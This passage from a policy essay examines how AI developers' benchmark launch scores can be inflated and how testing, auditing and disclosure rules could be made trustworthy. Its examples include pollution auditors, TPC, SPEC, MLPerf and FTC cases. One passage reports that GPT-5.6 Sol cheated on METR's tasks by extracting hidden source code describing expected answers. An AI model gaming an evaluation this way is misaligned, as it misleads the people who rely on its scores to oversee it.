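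Truong and colleagues warn that a company that owns a private test may sell access or advice to the developers it ranks. Keeping the questions private also makes mistakes in them harder to find, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. The test's custodian should therefore publish sample questions and have outside experts check the rest.

Testers can also write questions after the developer has frozen its model, so that the developer can't do a private run on them. Truong and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones. Chance can't explain that difference, but the newer problems may also have been harder, so every rival has to answer the same new questions. Good questions take time to write, and a small set gives imprecise scores. With 100 new questions and scores around 80%, a lead has to exceed about 8 points to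 be statistically significant, even when the testers compare the models question by question.

The custodian of a held-out test can log every request for it, along with the fingerprint of the model tested. The log would show how many versions the developer tried before the one it reported, which Chatbot Arena's users can't find out. A student in Hofman and colleagues' study suggested similar logs for data preparation and training.

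The custodian can then limit the number of attempts, so that the developer gains less from reporting only its best result. The limit has to apply to each launch rather than each model name, or a developer could get more attempts by submitting copies under new names. Kaggle gives contestants feedback on one set of data during a contest and ranks them on another, so they can improve their models without learning the final answers.

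Logs and limits don't work for a public benchmark, because anyone can download it and run it unobserved. A plan should therefore include at least one primary benchmark that the developer could not have run before registering. In the sample plan, the company could replace the 200 science questions with a held-out set and keep the two public tests for comparison with Heron 1.

### What a plan costs

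Developers often adjust their models in the last days before a launch. If Heron 2 changes after March 23, its fingerprint will change too, and the old scores will no longer describe the product. Repeating a multiple-choice test costs little, but a single run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost more than $25,000. A plan also shouldn't give a company a reason to delay an urgent safety fix. The company could launch the repaired model with the old scores, clearly labelled, and publish new ones within two weeks.

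A plan can also commit people to a bad decision. One of Hofman and colleagues' students registered a method for filling in missing survey answers, later decided that another was better, but kept the worse one because of the plan. Both Hofman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues allow changes as long as the evaluator reports them. But a developer could use this freedom to change every inconvenient item, so it should publish the result under the original plan next to the revised one wherever it can still calculate both.

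*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites a survey in which researchers said that registering their plans caused stress and lengthened their projects, though they still recommended it. But Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses registration to speed up its evaluations. A developer would probably lose the most time on its first plan, since it could reuse much of the text and software for later launches.

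Competitors could learn about an upcoming product from a public plan. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the plan's cryptographic fingerprint at first and the full text at launch. But it could then file ten sealed plans with different primary benchmarks and open only the one that made its model look best. To prevent this, the registry would have to announce how many sealed plans each developer had filed and open all of them after a fixed period.

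Some details should stay private for longer, such as the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same method could work for a plan, as long as the body receives the plan before the tests begin and confirms afterwards that the developer reported every result it promised to report.

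## How to choose who runs the test and who pays for it

A developer that registers a plan commits to publishing certain results, but someone still has to run the tests and report the scores truthfully. An outside tester helps only if it has less reason than the developer to inflate the model's scores. That depends on who selects the tester, who pays it, what access it gets, who can edit or block its report, and who checks its work.

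| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Access | Who can edit or block the report | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Full | Developer | Usually nobody |
| Evaluator invited by the developer | Developer | Developer or donors | Unreleased models, some internal records | Often the developer, at least for confidential material | Usually nobody |
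| Independent evaluator | Itself | Donors or its own customers | Released models only | Nobody | Readers, if it publishes logs |
| Commercial leaderboard | Itself | Investors and customers, including developers it ranks | Released models, plus any that developers submit early | The leaderboard | Outside researchers with partial data |
| Pooled fund | The fund, ideally at random | All developers, through a levy | Set by the fund's rules | Nobody, apart from narrow redactions | A second tester |
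| Government tester | Government | Taxpayers | Set by law or voluntary agreement | Government | Legislators and courts |

These are typical answers, except that no pooled fund for AI testing exists yet, so that row describes how one could work.

Evaluators mostly have to give up some freedom to get access. One that uses a released model like any other customer can publish whatever it finds, but it can't test the model before launch or see which results the developer left out. An evaluator invited by the developer sees more but must accept the developer's terms. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit METR, lists 15 model evaluations that METR published between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download.

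OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with invited evaluators, who must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. An evaluator that hopes to be invited again may still want to please OpenAI.

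When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its report needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

That evaluation also shows how much a score can depend on the tester's judgment. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust, but a tester that wanted to please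 OpenAI could have published only the largest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how selection and payment affect testers comes from pollution control. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many industrial plants to undergo regular environmental audits. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

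- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so at least 88% of the plants over the limit were reported as within it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

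Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. Their honesty therefore depended on how the job was set up, and looking for more honest auditors would not have addressed the main problem.

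The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve without the common fund or the repeat measurements. Gujarat's regulator could also punish violators, and plants could not refuse an audit. Nobody has similar power over AI launch scores. AI testing would be easier in one respect, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, while a second tester can run exactly the same model if the first has recorded its fingerprint.

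### Vehicle inspections and credit ratings

Competition among testers may not improve their work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Drivers chose their station, and price limits left stations little room to compete by charging less.

Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. A driver wants a pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station the driver uses. The study did not assign competitors at random, so other differences between neighborhoods may explain part of the pattern. The loss of customers makes the researchers' explanation more convincing, because it would give stations a reason to be lenient.

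Companies that issue bonds can shop for credit ratings in a similar way, by getting preliminary opinions from several agencies and paying for the most favorable one. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows in a theoretical model that this inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the issuer picks the rating that errs most in its favor. The problem is worse for complex assets because agencies disagree more about them.

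The formula for the best of several model variants also applies to choosing among testers. With three honest testers, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a multiple-choice test, a developer gains about 1.3 points by choosing the highest. If the standard deviation is 5 points on an agentic test, where each tester uses its own harness, the gain is about 4.2 points.

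Agencies may also become more lenient to win business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of the agency Fitch in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

Who pays has an effect separate from who runs the test. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings until 1974, when it started to charge issuers too. Its ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

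If AI developers can choose among evaluators and discard unwelcome results, having more evaluators could make published scores less reliable. Competition among evaluators should work better when the people who use the scores pay for them, because they want accurate scores. But published scores are easy to copy, so most users will wait for someone else to pay.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

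In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR accepts no payment, but it can use Anthropic's models for free. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower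 rights to publish.

The first major report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This suggests that closer access doesn't always let the public see more, at least on commercially sensitive subjects.

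OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

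Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

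Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

Neither company's arrangement covers the benchmark scores in launch posts. METR's work at Anthropic consists of risk assessments, and OpenAI's program begins with safeguards and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). METR's report on Anthropic came closest to checking capability scores, because it used the company's own index of benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the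 figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Embedded evaluators could also check launch scores at little extra cost. With access to internal test records, they could count the benchmarks and model variants that a developer tried and compare them with those reported in its launch post, which no other outsider can do. They could then publish the number of missing results without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

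People disagree about whether these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

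METR does have its own money. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It is also evidently willing to publish findings that are unwelcome to Anthropic, its host. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But Gyges is right that METR cannot stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

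Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither was available yet.

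### FrontierMath and Arena

Organizations that create or run benchmarks can have conflicts of interest too. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI planned to hold back.

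Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted Epoch should have been more open with its contributors. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to critics that the company didn't download the problems until long after it had finalized o3's training data, and that it hadn't used them to guide the model's development.

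No public evidence contradicts that account. The later gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI had used a different model and settings from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also published the lower score, which was awkward for its funder. Still, the public has only OpenAI's word that it didn't train on the problems.

The 50 held-back problems allow a partial check. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 250 fully accessible problems and on the other 50 is

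√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] ≈ 6.7 points.

The model's score on the accessible problems would have to be about 13 points higher before chance became an unlikely explanation. A larger held-back set would allow the check to detect smaller differences.

Arena has a continuing conflict of interest because it earns money from developers whose models it ranks. It grew out of a university research project, became a company in 2025, and began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that customers were using the service at a rate of about $30 million a year. A developer that dislikes its ranking could stop buying. Singh and colleagues had already accused Arena of favoring a few large developers, which Arena denied. When it became a company, Arena promised that its leaderboard would not be biased towards or against any provider.

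Users' votes determine the scores, so a customer can't buy a higher one directly. But Arena decides how often each model appears, how private testing works and when to retire a model, and these decisions could help a paying customer without changing any votes. To address this concern, Arena could publish how much revenue it gets from each developer it ranks and let an auditor check whether customers' models appear more often than equally good models from other developers.

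### Pooled funds, supervised tests and levels of assurance

A pooled fund for launch scores could copy most of the Gujarat design. Every developer would pay a levy, and the fund would randomly assign a tester to each launch and pay the tester a fixed fee. The tester would get the model at least a week before launch, run it in both a standard harness and the developer's own, and publish both scores on launch day. A second tester would repeat a random part of the first tester's work.

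The cost looks manageable. Baack and colleagues counted 139 releases from 11 developers in 2025. If testers ran ten benchmarks on each release at an average cost of $5,000 and repeated a fifth of the runs, the total would be

139 × 10 × $5,000 × 1.2 ≈ $8.3 million a year.

Forty staff at $300,000 each would raise the total to about $20 million, or less than $2 million per developer. These assumptions are rough, and a single ARC-AGI-3 run can cost five times the assumed average. But METR's recent commitments alone are more than three times that total, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

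Getting developers to participate is harder. A developer that expects a poor result can refuse to join, and one in a hurry may not want to hand over its model a week early. The fund also needs enough qualified testers to make random assignment worthwhile, and specialized fields such as virology may have too few. If developers controlled the fund's board, they could choose lenient rules for everyone, so they should have no seats on it, and no single company should provide a large share of the money.

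The fund would also need rules on how developers quote its results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that the ARC Prize Foundation, not OpenAI, administers ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI still mixed scores from different harnesses in its launch table. The fund could require anyone who quotes a score to name the harness. It could also publish its own table that uses the same harness for every model.

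With supervised testing, the developer runs the benchmark on its own computers while an outsider checks the model's fingerprint, watches the run and keeps the logs. This is cheaper than a full independent run and suits models too sensitive to leave the building. To save more time, the supervisor could let the developer run all the tests and then repeat a few. Suppose a developer inflated k of its ten scores and the supervisor repeats two at random. The chance of picking at least one inflated score is

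1 − [(10 − k)(9 − k)/90],

which is 20% if the developer inflated one score and 53% if it inflated three. The supervisor has to choose after the developer submits its scores, or the developer will know which ones to report honestly. Like any rerun, this could still miss small exaggerations and omitted tests.

Government testers don't depend on developers for money, and a law could give them access that a private tester would have to negotiate. But governments have their own interests. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the US commerce secretary presented it as proof of American dominance in AI. The results may well be accurate, but they would have been more convincing from a tester with no stake in the rivalry between the US and China.

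"Independently tested" can mean many things, so readers would benefit from a label that states how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of safety and security. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public material and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

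A similar scale for launch scores could go from the developer's own unverified number, to an independent run, to an independent run plus a check of internal records for missing results. Each step would cost more and require more access. The label would also have to list the audited scores, since readers might otherwise assume the audit covered every score in the launch post.

Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and an "auditor of auditors". They model this overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It deliberately reviews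 riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. US companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the board's findings suggest that inspection doesn't fully make up for that.

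## How to write disclosure rules that can be enforced

An outside tester can measure a score honestly and still have no say in how the developer quotes it. Controlling that takes a rule, and "developers must report benchmarks fairly" won't do, because reasonable people could argue about almost every launch table. An enforceable rule needs:

- a defined claim, so that everyone knows which statements it covers
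- required records, so that a dispute turns on documents instead of memories
- someone entitled to check those records
- a correction procedure with a deadline
- a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of getting caught

Computer makers have written rules of this kind for themselves since the late 1980s, although they compete as hard as AI developers do.

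### Database tests and their auditors

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is an industry group that sets tests for database systems. Its best-known test, TPC-C, simulates a wholesale supplier and counts how many new orders a system can process per minute. An auditor has to approve each result, and the company has to publish a full disclosure report describing the system and how it ran the test.

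A TPC (1998) report on the GP7000 server gives the system's speed (20,170.63 transactions per minute), its total cost over five years ($2,224,842), its cost per unit of speed ($110.30) and the date it would be available, nearly six months later. The report names the auditor, who checked the method, pricing and configuration. A company can still get the top speed with a very expensive machine, but readers will see the price next to the speed. OpenAI gave no such price with its livestream figure for the o3 preview on FrontierMath.

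Competitors can challenge a result after publication. Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2008) mentions a sixty-day "under review" period for new results. The Telecommunications Technology Association's *TPC-C Full Disclosure Report* (2026) shows that the system is still in use.

Challenges can take too long to protect buyers. Bill Gates presented record TPC-C results when Microsoft launched Windows 2000 in February 2000. The TPC disqualified them in late June, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000). Microsoft had already benefited from the record for four months. It called the reason for the disqualification a technicality, reran the tests and announced new results in July.

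### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors. Its run rules require companies to disclose enough for someone else to repeat the test. On a result page from December 2025, SPEC (2025) lists the compiler version, the firmware's release month, the memory and the power settings. It also gives the time for every run, in order, with the median marked.

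The page has room for two scores. The "base" score uses restricted settings that are largely the same for every program in the test, while the optional "peak" score allows separate tuning for each program. The company that submitted this result left "peak" blank. AI developers could copy this arrangement by always publishing a score at the default settings and optionally adding a maximum-effort score.

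SPEC's disclosure rules did not prevent a large problem with Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge" of one benchmark, xalancbmk, to make it run faster, which resembles an AI developer preparing a model for a particular test. In February 2024, SPEC attached a note to more than 2,000 published results, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* later put the number above 2,600.

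The overall score for this type of test is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, which limits the effect of any one of them. If the compiler made xalancbmk 50% faster, the overall score would rise by

1.5^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 4.1%.

That is still enough to change the order of two similar processors. Companies had disclosed which compiler they used, but readers couldn't tell from that what the compiler was doing. Disclosure did make the correction easier, since SPEC could presumably find the affected results by compiler version. SPEC also left the results online with the note attached, so buyers who had relied on one could learn what was wrong with it.

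### MLPerf and review by rivals

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Under its 2024 rules, companies submit their code, logs and system descriptions by a common deadline. Each must then review at least one other company's submission. An objection must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. The companies try to agree on each objection and vote if they can't. Each company has one vote, even on objections to its own work. If a vote is tied and no neutral official is available, a random number generator decides.

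MLCommons publishes results about four weeks after submission. Any member can still object later, and MLCommons marks a result as non-compliant if fixing the problem would cut performance by more than 5%.

MLPerf also has a good rule for unreleased products. A company may enter one as a "preview", but must soon submit the version it sells and show equal or better performance, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLCommons marks the preview result invalid. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to match its 25% on FrontierMath with the o3 that customers could buy, or have that score marked invalid.

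Auditors can check whether a system gives the test special treatment. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, suggests removing a layer from the AI model before running it. The altered model should give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, the system may be looking them up instead of calculating them.

Auditors also repeat some runs and treat a difference of more than 2% as material. That threshold is too strict for many AI scores. On GPQA Diamond, 2% of a score of 85% is 1.7 points, and two honest single runs of GPT-5 would differ by more than that about 40% of the time. A rule for AI scores should base its tolerance on the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

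MLPerf's rules make selective reporting easy. Companies receive a summary of everyone's results on the day of submission and can withdraw any of their own until the third week of review. A company can therefore see where it lost and remove those results before the public sees them. The proceedings are confidential, and MLCommons eventually deletes the private records.

| Scheme | Who checks | What it catches | What gets through |
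|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-C | An auditor before publication, competitors afterwards | Wrong numbers, hidden prices | Unpublished runs, errors found after the launch |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | SPEC, and anyone with the same system | Missing settings, results that others can't repeat | Tuning hidden inside a compiler, until someone finds it |
| MLPerf | Rivals and auditors | Forbidden code, previews that never become products | Withdrawn results, products that a company never enters |

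AI developers could hardly delay every launch by four weeks for a review like MLPerf's, and might not let competitors read their code. But they could launch with unverified scores and have them reviewed afterwards. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* already require a company that skips the review to write "unverified" next to each score. Any comparison between systems must also state differences in version, category and verification.

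Anyone can report a violation, and the company then has three business days to take the claim down. Penalties range from a request for a correction to a ban on future submissions and a permanent mark on the results. MLCommons can enforce these rules partly because it owns the MLPerf trademark, and other benchmark owners could use their benchmarks' names in the same way. However, none of these penalties would cost a large developer much money.

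### Advertising law

A score used to sell a model is a factual claim, so ordinary advertising law applies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a performance claim that is false or that the company lacked good evidence for at the time. Its case against Workado, a small software company, is an example.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model was trained to classify academic writing, but customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. On non-academic text from AI models, it was right about 53% of the time. The 98% figure failed at least on representativeness, even if it was accurate for academic essays.

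The settlement contains most of what a good disclosure rule needs. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and it must keep that evidence. If it makes a claim on its website, it must post a description of the evidence there within a day. It also had to email customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years.

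The penalty is the weak part. The order required no payment, though the FTC warned that each later violation could cost up to $53,088. At the 12.5% chance of detection in the earlier example, deterring score inflation worth $10 million would take a penalty above $80 million, or about 1,500 violations at the maximum rate. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that to get money for a first offense under the FTC Act alone, the agency must win an administrative case and then sue in federal court.

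DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 about exaggerated AI claims. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses, so selling only to companies doesn't protect a developer from enforcement. But none of the cases DLA Piper describes concerns the benchmark table from a leading developer's model launch. The 45-point gap in Workado's case was also far easier to prove than a gap of two or three points would be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

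The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI but still acts against deception. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, while continuing to pursue false claims about what AI products can do. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which misrepresenting how often an AI system is wrong may count as deceiving customers. Under the draft, companies also can't hide disclosures about a system's aims in fine print. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to benchmarks, a misleading headline score might still count as deceptive even if a footnote disclosed the unusual settings.

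Competitors in the United States can also sue over false advertising or complain to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body. Its decisions aren't binding, but *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them. The European Union's rules on comparative advertising address benchmark comparisons more directly. They allow a company to compare its product with a rival's only on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. Many of the benchmark tables published at model launches would probably not meet that standard.

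### A hallucination rate in Texas

American states have their own consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarized patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General concluded that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the two sides announced a settlement in September 2024.

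A claim like this needs a lot of evidence. If the true rate of severe errors were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in n summaries would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, checking that many would take 25,000 hours. A regulator who asked for the test records could therefore judge whether the claim had support without measuring the true rate.

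Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. It paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, and according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it disputed that its figures were inaccurate. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Texas needed no new AI law to bring the case.

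### Securities law

Benchmark scores may also influence investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began bringing cases in 2024 against investment advisers who had misrepresented their use of AI, according to Fleischaker, and shareholders filed several class actions over AI claims in 2026. Securities laws matter more to AI developers as they prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October.

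A company is liable for a materially false statement in an effective registration statement even if it did not intend to deceive. For other public statements, such as launch posts, shareholders generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The law can also apply to some selective reporting. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A developer could be telling a half-truth if it claims in a table that its model "leads on coding" while withholding three coding tests that the model lost, but probably not if it leaves coding out of the table entirely.

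Shareholders would also have to show that the score mattered to a reasonable investor. A difference of two points on one benchmark probably wouldn't, and a defendant could point out that Alphabet's shares fell on the day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a major index. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the false claim were about an ability that drives most of the company's sales.

### Laws about AI risk

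New laws on advanced AI mainly cover what developers report about danger, rather than benchmark scores in general.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Statements covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it; large developers' statements about following their own safety frameworks | $1 million per violation |
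| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the European Commission has had power to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since August 2026 | Technical documentation and risk reports for regulators, including test results | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

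California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated score in ordinary coding, but it could cover a deliberately low score on a hacking test if the developer used the score to argue that its model was safe.

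The European rules cover more test results, because the documentation also describes what a model can do. But developers give much of that documentation to regulators, not the public, and the code doesn't set a format for launch tables. A developer could send regulators a complete account and still advertise only its best five results.

### A model rule for launch scores

The following rule combines the better parts of these schemes.

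1. Scope. This rule covers every benchmark score that a developer publishes to promote a model, from the first announcement until six months after release.
2. Model identity. The developer states the exact version tested, its fingerprint and whether customers can use it. If they can't, the word "preview" appears next to the score. The developer must match the score with the released version within 60 days of release or withdraw it.
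3. Settings. The developer states the harness, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and cost per task. Next to any score from other settings, it gives the score at the default settings. The table itself shows where rivals' scores come from and how their settings differ.
4. Attempts. The developer states the number of attempts per question, the number of complete runs and whether the score is an average or the best result.
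5. Omitted results. The developer lists every benchmark it completed on the released version or on any other candidate for release, and says how many candidates it tested. If it reported a benchmark for its previous model of the same kind, it publishes the new score or explains why it hasn't. A named executive signs the list as complete.
6. Change log. For every change to a published score, including a rival's, the developer records the date, the old and new numbers and the reason. Old entries stay online.
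7. Checks. The developer keeps all logs for three years and shows them to an independent checker within ten business days of a request. Anyone may ask the checker to investigate.
8. Corrections and penalties. The developer corrects an error within three business days of confirming it, as prominently as it published the original. It pays no fine for an honest mistake that it reports first. For a knowingly false statement, it pays 10% of the model's revenue from the first 90 days.

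The fine needed to deter developers from inflating scores depends on an estimate of the share of violations that investigators can prove. If inflating scores raises revenue by 2% and investigators prove one case in four, the fine must exceed 2% / 0.25 = 8% of revenue. If they prove only one in ten, it must exceed 20%, so the enforcer should revise the fine as it learns how many violations it misses.

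Item 5 requires a signature because the law punishes false statements more readily than omissions. An outsider who finds a missing benchmark today usually can't show that the developer did anything wrong. Once an executive has signed a statement that the list is complete, the same omission makes that statement false, and one internal log or former employee can prove it.

A change log for the imaginary Heron 2 might look like this:

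| Date | Score | Old (%) | New (%) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Heron 2, coding | 71.0 | 70.2 | Four of 500 tasks had passed after the time limit |
| April 9 | Kestrel 5, science | 78.5 | 80.0 | The harness had cut off long answers |

With a log like this, reporters would not have had to reconstruct the GPT-6 Astra revisions from archived pages. A log also shows whose scores the errors favored. Both errors here favored Heron 2. That proves nothing by itself, but a long run of errors in the same direction would justify an audit.

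A benchmark owner could make most of the rule a condition of using the benchmark's name, and a large customer could write it into contracts. Enforcing the fine would require a contract or a law.

### Objections to the rule

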